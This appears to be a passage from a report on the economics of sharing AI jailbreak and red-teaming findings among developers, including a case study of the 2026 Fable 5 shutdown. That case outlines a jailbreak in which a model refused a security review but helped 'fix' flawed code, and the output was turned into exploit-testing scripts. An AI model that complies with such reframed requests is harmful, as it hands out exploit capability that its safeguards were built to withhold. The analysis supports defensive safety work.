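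Frontier developers sell to other companies, as the provider does, but they also compete with one another, as the businesses do, so a pool would remove some of their reward for red-teaming. In the Cournot model, if a developer and its rival both get the same small cost cut, the developer's profit rises by only 1 − s/2 times as much as it would if the developer alone got the cut, which is 60% as much when s is 0.8. A pool that shares every finding for free therefore discourages red-teaming even if no developer expects to benefit from the others' work. Paying contributors could restore the incentive.

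Safety investment can exceed the level that maximises industry profit without being too high for society. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. Its main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Even by that measure, two competing businesses always invest too little, though three or more can invest too much if their products are similar enough.

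### When a rival's failure hurts everyone

The leader can gain from its rival's problems, but a serious accident at one developer could also damage the others. Customers might lose confidence in AI products generally, and lawmakers might respond with rules that bind every company. Attackers who succeed against one model can try the same technique on others.

These shared harms can make it worthwhile to give a finding away. In the first case in the table, sharing a finding that closes 1% of the gap between the two developers' costs would cost the leader about 0.3% of its profit. If a serious accident at the follower would cost the leader half its profit, the leader should give the finding away if doing so reduces the chance of the accident by more than about 0.64 percentage points. In the second case, where no price suited both developers, the contributor's loss exceeded its rival's gain by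 less than 0.001, so even a small shared benefit would make a deal possible.

Each of these effects can also run the other way. After an accident, some customers may give up on AI, but others may switch to a developer with a better record. New rules may burden the whole industry or mainly the company that caused them. An attacker who can no longer break into one model may turn to another, so fixing a rival's weak safeguards could bring its attackers to the leader. Whether a developer gains or loses on balance probably depends on the kind of finding. A method for getting help with a biological weapon threatens all developers if anyone uses it successfully, while a trick that makes a chatbot insult its users mostly embarrasses the company that runs it.

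Economists studied similar questions in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to share computer security information through industry Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that companies that share information spend less on security but can still be more secure, because they reach a given level of protection more cheaply. Without further incentives, however, each company would try to use the others' information while withholding its own. This resembles the free-rider problem in red-teaming, except that companies can also break their promise to share.

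In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) modelled competing companies and found that sharing security information is more valuable when their products are closer substitutes. Tsoy and Konstantinov reached almost the opposite conclusion about sharing data. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, better security raises demand and can soften price competition, so both companies may benefit, whereas in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, the company with more data can lose its advantage by sharing.

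The Cournot model can produce either pattern. When s is 0.8 and sharing lowers both developers' costs from 0.5 to 0.3, each one's profit roughly doubles, from 0.032 to 0.0625, and neither needs to pay the other. The leader loses only when it starts well ahead. Developers that are about equally safe therefore have much less reason to fear sharing than a reader might infer from the table, particularly if customers worry about AI security in general rather than one company's record.

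### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market because of a single finding. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence.

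Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report at Anthropic's request, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

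*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

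On the afternoon of 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The Commerce Department's letter followed shortly after 5 p.m. and barred Anthropic from giving access to either model to any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

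#### Who knew first

Accounts differ on whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic and that Jassy's calls came afterwards. The Miami Herald (2026) reports, in *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged*, that the researchers went to the Commerce Department rather than directly to Anthropic. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

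Amazon's reason for running the tests is also unclear. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

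#### How serious the finding was

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

Moussouris went further and argued that the technique was not a jailbreak, since defenders need a model that can fix code and test the fix. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls.

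Officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat, because none had reached Mythos's level. Another person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what the technique revealed. Most of it comes from Anthropic and an expert it consulted, but the tests are specific, and outsiders could repeat many of them on public models. The government didn't publish a comparable analysis. A modest demonstration could still have worried officials if they thought it was a first step towards the stronger underlying capabilities.

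Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which made the product slightly worse for legitimate users.

#### What the finding cost

Anthropic lost its two newest models for 19 days while it was preparing to go public. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their operations lost access without notice. The Miami Herald reported that a contract tied to Anthropic's expected share price fell by about 3.7% on a cryptocurrency exchange. The same percentage fall in the company's latest valuation of $965 billion would be about $36 billion, but such a market is a poor guide to the true loss.

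A forecaster at FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the harm to Anthropic's worst-case prospects disappeared once the government lifted the controls. Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

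A finding can therefore harm the developer it concerns far more than its technical severity would suggest. If a developer puts a jailbreak of its own model into a pool, one of the recipients might take it to a government, even if they gain no customers from it. Even a small chance of losing a flagship product for weeks could outweigh any payment rivals would offer for one jailbreak.

The episode is much weaker evidence about the competitive loss in the Cournot model. No rival used Amazon's finding to improve its own model and win customers. Anthropic's loss came from a government order, and the finding was not the order's only cause. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months, and Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The same finding about another company's model might have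 led only to a quick fix.

Unlike an ordinary rival, Amazon also stood to lose from Anthropic's troubles. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to that relationship. Yet Anthropic bore most of the loss, and it had no say in whether Amazon passed on the report.

The model of one finding assumes that the developer holding a finding bears the loss from sharing it. That assumption fails if pool members test one another's models, because paying the company that found a flaw would not compensate the company whose model has it. The pool would need that company's consent, or would have to pay it as well.

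Other developers were affected too. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release, which a person familiar with the matter called a de facto licensing regime. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This supports the idea that one developer's jailbreak can bring regulation on its rivals, although those rivals may have gained customers while Fable 5 was offline.

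Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested in *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) that the order might also make AI companies less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government and lead them to keep more models to themselves. Anthropic responded by promising the government more information, including prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A developer that joins a pool might therefore have to assume that its most serious findings will reach the government too.

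## Developers that both give and receive, and what refusing to join is worth

Every frontier developer has findings of its own, so each member of a pool would be both a supplier and a customer. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem instead assumes that everyone knows in advance who will sell and who will buy. In that case, the seller can benefit from lying only by overstating its loss, and the buyer only by understating its gain. A participant that might end up on either side has less reason to misreport in either direction.

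### Partners who might buy or sell

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied partners who each own a share of one asset. Each partner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to it, and these values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Efficiency requires the partner who values the asset most to buy out the others.

Suppose two partners each own half of an asset, and each one's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A partner with a value of 0.5 is as likely to buy as to sell. If it overstates its value, it gets a better price when it sells but pays more when it buys. These effects cancel, so it needs no information rent to tell the truth. It is also the type with the least to gain from taking part. In the sale of a dataset, by contrast, the types most reluctant to take part were at the extremes.

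The calculation is short. Under an efficient rule, a partner with value v gets the asset with probability v, so honesty requires that its payoff rise with v at the rate v. By refusing, a partner with share r keeps something worth rv. It is most tempted to refuse when v equals r, and a mechanism that satisfies it there must give it at least (v² + r²)/2 at every other value. This averages 1/6 + r²/2. The two partners together therefore need 1/3 + (r_1² + r_2²)/2, while the asset is worth 2/3 on average to whichever of them values it more. Efficiency is possible without a subsidy if and only if

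r_1² + r_2² ≤ 2/3,

which means that each share must lie between about 21% and 79%. A sole owner and a buyer would need 5/6, which is 1/6 more than the asset provides. This is the subsidy that the sale of one jailbreak dataset required. Equal partners need only 7/12, which leaves 1/12 to spare.

Equal partners can both submit bids, with the higher bidder taking the asset and paying the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, each bids half the square of its value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, so the buyer pays 0.24 for a half that is worth 0.4 to it and 0.2 to the seller. A partner can still lose on a particular sale. With values of 0.5 and 0.4, the seller gets only 0.045 for a half it values at 0.2. But each partner gains on average, whatever its value.

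Cramton and colleagues prove that equal ownership shares allow efficiency for any number of partners and any distribution of values, and that sole ownership never does. When values are uniformly distributed, 58% of the possible ways to divide ownership between two partners allow efficiency, compared with 99% for six partners.

### Why findings are different

A developer that shares a finding still has it, unlike a partner that sells its stake in an asset. Each developer also starts as the sole holder of its own findings and has none of its rivals'. An exchange between two developers is therefore more like two separate sales in opposite directions than the break-up of a partnership.

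Suppose two developers each hold one finding. Each developer's loss from sharing its own finding and gain from receiving its rival's are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer can overstate its loss and understate its gain at the same time, and neither lie makes the other less effective. Efficient sharing therefore requires a subsidy of 1/6 for each finding, or 1/3 in total, the same as if four different companies had made the two deals.

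Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, explain this failure in general terms. They consider types that can stay out without reducing efficiency, because the efficient outcome would be the same anyway. In the example, a developer with a loss of 1 and a gain of 0 is such a type, since it should neither give nor receive. If every participant might be of such a type, and there is usually more than one way to divide the gains that no subgroup could improve on by itself, then efficient bargaining is impossible without a subsidy. (When a refusal affects the other participants, the same type must also be the one whose refusal hurts them most.)

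The two temptations offset each other only if the same private fact raises both the loss and the gain. This could happen if a developer with more revenue at stake both loses more by helping a rival and gains more by avoiding its own failure. Suppose each developer's loss and gain are the same number t, between 0 and 1. A developer that exaggerates t gets more for its own finding but pays more for its rival's. It is efficient for the developer with the lower t to share with the other, which creates a surplus of 1/3 on average. The information rents come to only 1/6, so no subsidy is needed.

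But developers that gain more from the pool could also lose less by contributing to it. For example, a developer with weak safeguards and few customers might gain a lot from others' findings and lose little by sharing its own. If the gain is t and the loss is 1 − t, every developer wants to seem reluctant, and the necessary subsidy is again 1/3. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common among AI developers.

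Research on trade in several assets also suggests caution. Yenmez (2012), in *Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently*, studied agents who each want one of several different goods. Efficient trade is possible if they own equal shares of every good, but not if each owns a separate good. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, studied two agents who each own one asset and may value the pair at more or less than the sum of the separate values. If the assets are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful, no distribution of values permits efficient trade without a subsidy. If they are complements, efficient trade is possible when one of the agents values the pair highly enough.

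Each agent is clearly the seller of its own asset and the buyer of the other agent's. An agent is most reluctant to take part when it values its own asset as highly as possible and the other's at nothing. Only the extra value of holding both assets together can make up for what such agents demand.

In Figueroa and Skreta's model, only one agent can have both assets, whereas two developers can each have both findings because findings can be copied. The direction of the result probably still carries over. If one developer has a set of attack prompts and the other has a tool for grading a model's answers, what each already has makes the other's finding more useful to it, which raises the gains from a swap above the losses. If both have found much the same flaw, neither gains much, and they are less likely to know in advance that a swap is worthwhile.

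### A pool that shares by default

Ownership matters in these models because it determines what happens if the parties make no deal. The equivalent for findings is a default rule for what members share. Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, prove that efficient bargaining is possible when the default is the average of the efficient decision across the parties' possible types, provided that total surplus is convex in the decision.

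In the earlier example of the sale of one dataset, the holder's loss and the recipient's gain are each uniform between 0 and 1. Sharing is efficient half the time, so suppose the default is to toss a coin and share on heads. Before the toss, the developers can agree to share for certain or not to share at all. A holder with a small loss expects the recipient to pay it to share, while a holder with a large loss expects to pay the recipient to agree not to share. A holder in the middle doesn't know which will happen, so it gains nothing by misstating its loss.

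Efficient bargaining now adds 1/6 to what the coin toss would produce, and the information rents come to 1/12, so there is a surplus of 1/12 where a subsidy of 1/6 was needed before. A biased coin also works if the default probability is between about 21% and 79%, as in the partnership.

The holder must stay bound by the default after it learns how much it would lose by sharing. If it can leave then, the real default is not to share, and the original problem returns. The recipient can wait longer to commit. Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, show that efficient trade with a balanced budget is possible if the buyer decides whether to join after learning its value but the seller commits before learning its own. Developers might therefore do better to agree on a default before a round of red-teaming than to negotiate over the results.

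A less demanding rule would let the recipient take the finding at a fixed price unless the two agree on something else. At a price of 0.5, the subsidy needed for full efficiency falls from 1/6 to 1/24. But in Segal and Whinston's analysis of such options, a price close to either end of the range does worse than giving one side the right to decide.

### Swapping everything

Members could also hand over all their findings and pay nothing. Such a barter pool doesn't ask members what the findings are worth to them, so they have nothing to misreport. No money changes hands, so the budget balances. If every type of developer gains more from the others' findings than it loses by sharing its own, everyone joins. If every finding is also worth sharing, the pool meets all four requirements. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, for the same reason that a fixed price worked when the recipient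 was sure to gain more than the holder would lose. (All this assumes the pool can tell whether members have handed over everything.)

A developer can be more certain of gaining from joining if it swaps many findings at once. Suppose each finding costs its holder between 0 and 1 to share and benefits the recipient by between 0.5 and 1.5, with all values equally likely and independent. If two developers swap one finding each, each has a 1/8 chance of losing by it, so at least one refuses 23% of the time. If they swap 100 each, each developer expects costs of about 50 and benefits of about 100. High and low values largely average out, so the chance that either developer loses overall is negligible.

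Members of the barter pool share a few findings that they should have kept, but the pool still achieves 96% of the possible gain. A fixed price achieved 81% when developers traded such findings one at a time.

In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) found a related advantage in negotiating over many items together. In their theory and laboratory experiments, parties could trade efficiently if they knew the largest total gain available, even without knowing which combination of items would produce it, as long as the negotiation was rich enough for them to explore the combinations.

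Averaging helps only if the losses from sharing different findings are largely independent. A developer that fears a lawsuit may lose more from sharing any of its findings, and a larger bundle doesn't reduce that risk. A new competitor or a coming share sale could have a similar effect.

### When the leader would rather stay out

The developer with the most findings learns the least from a barter pool, and it also strengthens its rivals. In the Cournot model of the previous section, with two developers and a substitutability s of 0.8, the leader gains from an exchange only if its own cost falls by at least 40% as much as its rival's. The threshold rises with more members because the leader strengthens several competitors at once. If all the followers' costs fall by the same amount, the leader's must fall by at least 57% of that amount in a pool of three and 77% in a pool of six.

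Suppose there are three developers, a leader with a cost of 0.32 and two followers with costs of 0.40. Exchanging all their findings would lower everyone's cost to 0.30. The leader's cost would fall by only a fifth as much as each follower's, and its profit would drop from 0.0478 to 0.0378, so it would refuse to swap. But each follower's profit would rise from 0.0231 to 0.0378, so together they could pay the leader nearly three times what it would lose.

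Once the leader needs a payment, private information matters again. The payment is smaller than the price of all the leader's findings, since the leader receives some findings in return, but the developers may be just as uncertain about how large it should be.

A developer with many findings isn't always a leader in this sense. It may have thousands of records of ordinary chatbot failures but few of attacks on coding agents, in which case it could learn a lot from a company with less data but different customers. This can't happen in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, where every record is equally useful. A leader is more likely to accept a swap if the pool covers several kinds of attack, because the leader is less likely to be ahead in all of them.

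### What a developer earns by refusing

These examples mostly assume that nothing changes when a developer refuses to join. But if two developers refuse to deal with a third, they can still pool data with each other, and the third then faces two stronger competitors.

Suppose three developers each have a cost of 0.4, and s is again 0.8. If two or all three pool their findings, each member's cost can fall to 0.3. Each developer earns 0.0278 without a pool and 0.0378 if all three pool. If only two pool, they earn 0.0454 each and the outsider earns 0.0168. How much the third developer would pay to join therefore depends on whether the other two would pool without it.

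| If the third developer refuses | Its profit outside | What joining is worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no pool | 0.0278 | 0.0100 |
| The other two pool and share nothing with it | 0.0168 | 0.0210 |
| The other two pool, and half the benefit reaches it anyway | 0.0263 | 0.0116 |
| The other two pool, and all the benefit reaches it anyway | 0.0378 | 0 |

Exclusion more than doubles what the third developer would pay, from 0.0100 to 0.0210. The increase comes from making the developer worse off if it refuses to join, whereas exclusion in the earlier example worked by deterring low reports.

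This can change whether an efficient pool is possible. In the earlier example of three recipients that gained either 1 or 3 from a finding, a low-gain developer expected to lose 0.1875 by joining, even under the most favourable charge. If it would lose more than that by refusing, it would join, and the pool would need no sponsor.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies the sale of an object that harms everyone who doesn't get it, such as a patent that lowers one competitor's costs. Because potential buyers can't avoid the harm by ignoring the sale, the seller does best by threatening that if a buyer refuses to take part, the object will go to the rival who would hurt that buyer most. The seller can then charge even buyers that end up with nothing. In one example with two buyers, the seller earns about 1.11 on average, although neither buyer ever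 values the object at more than 1.

The seller in this example wants revenue, and the sale can go ahead when it shouldn't or fail when it should go ahead. Developers that controlled a pool could likewise threaten to exclude a weaker rival to extract money from it, rather than to fund more sharing. The outsider in the table is about 40% worse off than if the pool had never existed, so joining is voluntary only in the sense that refusing would be worse.

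The founders also have a reason to keep the pool small. Each earns 0.0454 in a pool of two but only 0.0378 in a pool of three, so together they lose about 0.0151 by admitting the third developer. The third would pay up to 0.0210 to join, so an admission fee between those two amounts can leave all three better off.

This weakens the threat somewhat, because a developer can stay out at first and negotiate later. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give examples in which participants do this and the result is inefficient, even though the group can exclude outsiders. In the three-developer example, a developer that waited and then bargained perfectly would end up with 0.0227, compared with 0.0378 if it had joined a free pool at the start. But waiting could be better for the developer if the founders lost little by admitting it.

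### Staying out of a pool that helps everyone

If the benefits reach outsiders anyway, a developer may instead do better by refusing to join. Mark Walker's mechanism for funding red-teaming left each of three developers with a net gain of 12.5 compared with no red-teaming. But if the first developer refused, the other two would still buy 2.5 units instead of 5, and the first would get a benefit of 21.9 without paying. The second would also do better by refusing, with a gain of 20. Only the third would rather join, because the mechanism pays it to take part.

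Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, prove that this problem is general when nobody can exclude outsiders from a public good. They study mechanisms that, like Walker's, charge each participant a price equal to its own value for another unit. Under two standard kinds of preferences, no such mechanism always gives everyone a reason to join when the others do. The cases in which everyone would join become rarer as the group grows and eventually disappear. Simple voluntary contributions have the same problem, since a participant can gain by committing not to contribute while the others make up part of the difference.

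These results don't depend on private information. Saijo and Yamato assume that participants know one another's preferences, so revealing what every finding is worth would not solve the problem.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, raised the same objection to the idea that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome. In their model, people first decide whether to take part, and only participants can bargain. The outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

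Suppose six developers would each gain 2 from a shared set of test prompts that costs 5 to build. Once it exists, all six can use it. Those that join split the cost, and they build the set only if their combined gain covers it, which takes at least three members. If exactly three join, none of them wants to leave, because the set would not be built with only two members. The other three use it for free. This outcome is efficient, but nothing determines which three should pay. If each developer independently joins with the same probability, that probability is about 20% in equilibrium, and the set gets built about 9% of the time.

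Dixit and Olson also found that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium, and they outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) find that efficient equilibria exist for all-or-nothing projects, but that full participation can fail when the group can choose how much to provide. Red-teaming budgets can vary in this way, because the remaining members can continue with a smaller budget when one leaves.

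Efficiency also depends on the number of developers. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem*, voluntary negotiations between two players are efficient, but some situations with more than two players have no efficient equilibrium of the kind the paper studies. When there are only two developers, one that refuses to join has no deal between others to benefit from.

### Threatening to leave a rival less safe

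Excluding outsiders would remove much of this incentive to free-ride, but only if the members were willing to exclude them. Ordinary competitors probably would be, since each founder in the three-developer example earns 20% more by keeping the third developer out than by giving it the findings for free.

The threat is less credible for a single dangerous finding. As with the leader in the previous section, a small reduction in the risk of an accident can outweigh the profit lost by sharing the finding. Suppose a serious accident at the outsider would cost each founder half its profit. The founders should then give away a finding that closes 1% of the gap between the outsider's cost and theirs whenever this lowers the chance of the accident by more than about 0.35 percentage points. An outsider that expects them to reason this way has little reason to fear that they will withhold warnings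 about the worst attacks.

Withholding those warnings would also be hard to defend, because the outsider's users would remain exposed and a successful attack could harm the wider public. Exclusion would hurt customers even if there were no accidents. In the example, consumer surplus is 9% lower with two members than with three.

The members can't be sure that the threat will work, because they don't know exactly how much a rival would lose by joining. If it fails, they would have to carry it out, and these harms would follow. Some developers with the weakest safeguards may be among the most likely to stay out, if they also have the least money to pay the fee.

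A pool could instead send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve its test prompts, failed attacks and routine incident records for members. This would make membership less valuable, but developers might still have reason to join. If outsiders received half the benefit in the three-developer example, joining would still be worth 0.0116 to the third developer, slightly more than it would be worth if that developer's refusal stopped the pool from forming.

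## Data whose value only its holder knows

A developer deciding whether to join a pool has to judge what the other members' findings are worth to it before seeing them. In the examples so far, each recipient knew its own gain. But a developer that discovers a new kind of jailbreak may know better than any recipient how much that recipient would gain from the finding.

### Buying a finding unseen

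The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A developer that inspects a jailbreak before buying it has what it needs to start on a fix, and the holder can't take the jailbreak back.

Outside researchers already face this problem. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, the researcher submits a finding, and the company then grades it against a rubric the researcher hasn't seen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite complaints that participants have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it worked, and got only an automated reply.

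A developer that deals with the same few rivals every month has more reason to pay fairly, because those rivals could stop sending it findings. But the holder of a finding can't easily tell an honest low valuation from a dishonest one.

James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that an inventor without a patent can sometimes get paid even after revealing the invention to a buyer, by threatening to reveal it to the buyer's competitor. A developer contributing to a pool can't make this threat, because the pool is meant to give the finding to every member.

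The recipient's ignorance can prevent a deal even when both sides know it would be worthwhile. Suppose a finding's importance, q, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the holder knows it. Sharing costs the holder q, because a more important finding helps a competitor more, and it benefits the recipient by 1.5q. At a price of 0.8, only holders with q below 0.8 will sell. The average importance of their findings is 0.4, so the recipient would gain only 0.6 on average and refuses to pay 0.8. The same happens at every other price. George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970.

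No other procedure would do better here. Any mechanism must leave the holder information rents to stop it from exaggerating q, and these rents total at least twice the value that the deals create, so the developers share nothing without a subsidy. A fixed price was enough in the earlier example, where both sides knew that sharing was worthwhile, because the recipient knew its gain would exceed the price. Here a fixed price works only if the recipient gains at least 2q. It can then pay 1, which every holder accepts, for data worth at least 1 to it on average.

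### When the holder knows the recipient's gain

The holder often knows both its own loss from sharing and how serious the finding is for others. Suppose the loss can be anywhere between 2 and 4, and the recipient gains 5 from a serious finding and 1 from a trivial one. Developers should then share only the serious findings. A payment of 4 gets the holder to share every serious finding, but also every trivial one, because the holder can describe a trivial finding as serious. With a payment of 2, the holder shares almost nothing. With any payment in between, it shares some of each kind, because it compares the payment only with its own loss.

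Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved a general version of this in 2001. In their model, each participant's information has several parts, affects the others' gains and is statistically independent of what the others know. Except in special cases, no incentive-compatible mechanism is efficient. Unlike the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, this result holds even if nobody can refuse to join and an outsider covers any deficit. Efficient mechanisms can exist when a single number sums up what each participant knows, as long as information that means a participant should share more also makes it more willing to share.

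Claudio Mezzetti found a way around the problem in 2004. Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem assumes that the mechanism fixes the payments as soon as it has everyone's reports. Mezzetti's mechanism uses those reports to decide what to share, then sets the payments after the participants have seen and reported their actual gains. In the example, the holder receives 5 if the recipient reports a gain of 5, and 1 if it reports a gain of 1. The holder would lose at least 1 by sharing a trivial finding and earn at least 1 by sharing a serious one, so it shares only serious findings.

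The recipient's payment must not depend on its second report, because if it paid whatever gain it reported, it would always report a low one. If serious and trivial findings are equally common, the recipient could instead pay its average gain, a flat 2.5, in advance. An intermediary would then pay the holder 5 half the time and break even on average.

But in the second stage, the recipient has no reason either to tell the truth or to lie. If it competes with the holder, it has a reason to report a low gain, because that reduces what its rival is paid. The recipient may also not know its gain even afterwards, because if a fix prevents an attack, nobody sees the harm the attack would have done.

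A pool could instead base payments on something a neutral tester can measure, such as how often the attack succeeds against the recipient's model before the fix. The tester would need a copy of the model in a secure environment, because if it ran the attack through the recipient's ordinary service, the recipient could read the prompts in its logs and would have the finding before paying for it. Even the result alone reveals some information, since a developer that knows a certain kind of attack works may be able to find it without help.

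### Hiding a finding and faking one

A developer can easily hide a jailbreak but can't easily fake one, because others can test whether it works. A mechanism therefore has fewer kinds of lies to deter.

Sudipto Bhattacharya, Jacob Glazer and David Sappington used this asymmetry in a 1992 study of research joint ventures. In their model, companies decide how much of their knowledge to share and then choose how hard to work on the next innovation. A company can reveal less than it knows, but not more. They identified conditions under which licence fees lead the companies to share everything and then put in the efficient amount of effort. In 2000, Claude d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Louis-André Gérard-Varet studied bargaining between two rivals in a patent race in which the leader privately knows how much it has learned. They found that bargaining can still lead to full disclosure.

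Suppose a developer has up to ten findings to share with a pool, and only it knows how many. Everyone knows that sharing each finding costs the developer 1 and benefits a rival by 3. If the pool paid for unchecked claims, a developer with no findings would claim ten. If the pool instead pays 1.5 for each finding that a tester can reproduce, the developer shares all its findings. The pool doesn't need to pay extra to discourage false claims, because the test rules them out.

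A test can show that a finding works, but not how much its holder would lose by sharing it. If that loss is private and could be anywhere between 0 and 4, the holder can still exaggerate it to get a better price. The Myerson–Satterthwaite problem therefore remains even if the tester never makes a mistake. The two papers on research avoid the problem because in their models the loss from sharing follows from how much each company knows, so a company has no separate loss to exaggerate.

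Withholding is a more serious problem for the barter pool described in the previous section, where members hand over all their findings and pay nothing. A member that withholds its best jailbreak still receives everything the others contribute, and testing the submitted findings cannot reveal the missing one. If the pool pays for each finding, the member loses a payment by withholding it. Payments can therefore help even when every developer would gain from a complete exchange.

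The pool would need to decide what counts as one finding, because a developer paid per item could submit fifty variants of the same jailbreak. Recipients may not need every variant, so it would make more sense to pay for each new class of attack and to pay little or nothing for further variants.

Automated tests would also make mistakes. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports that an early version of its automated jailbreak evaluator had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If the second figure is the chance that the evaluator flags a harmless answer, a worthless finding would pass a single test about three times in ten. If errors are independent, requiring a finding to pass three tests would cut this to under 3% but would also reject about 43% of genuine findings. A pool that pays large sums would need human experts to check the results.

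### Records that nobody can rerun

An incident record describes something that happened to one company's users, and another company can't reproduce it. The holder usually has the only logs. It can omit embarrassing details or invent an incident, and it can cite its duty to protect users' privacy as a reason to withhold the evidence.

Audits would help. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 from a false record and an auditor checks one record in ten. If the developer keeps the money only when the record is not audited, a fine above $450,000 makes cheating unprofitable. But the auditor would need access to private conversations, and checking submitted records would not uncover those a developer left out.

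Researchers in machine learning have studied how to get companies to contribute honest data when nobody can check each item. In 2022, Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Wenshuo Guo and Michael Jordan proposed a payment-free mechanism for companies that train a model together. They found that free-riding could be catastrophic under simple sharing. Their mechanism gives each company a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributed. A pool could similarly give its most useful findings to the members that contribute the most, although rewarding quantity can also encourage companies to make data up.

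A year later, Yiding Chen, Xiaojin Zhu and Kirthevasan Kandasamy addressed fabricated data in a simple setting, where everyone wants to estimate the average of the same bell-shaped distribution and must pay to collect samples. Their mechanism compares each participant's data with the others' data and adds more noise to what the participant receives when the difference is larger. Collecting and reporting data honestly is a Nash equilibrium, in which the participants' combined costs and errors are at most twice the lowest possible total.

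Also in 2023, Florian Dorner, Nikola Konstantinov and colleagues studied competitors, who may send misleading information to make their rivals' models worse. They designed mechanisms that make honesty worthwhile and let the participants learn almost as well as if they were fully cooperating.

These early mechanisms relied on strong assumptions about the data. In 2025, Alex Clinton, Kandasamy and colleagues replaced the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution with a more general statistical test of whether two datasets come from the same source. They tried the method in simulations and on real text and images.

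Incident records fit this approach poorly, because companies have different products and users. A record unlike any other might be a fabrication, or it might be the first warning of a new kind of failure, which rivals would most want to see. A rule that penalises unusual submissions would discourage both. Comparison would work better for routine statistics, such as how often users attempt a known kind of misuse, especially if the companies agreed on definitions and adjusted for their different customers.

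### Betting on what rivals will report

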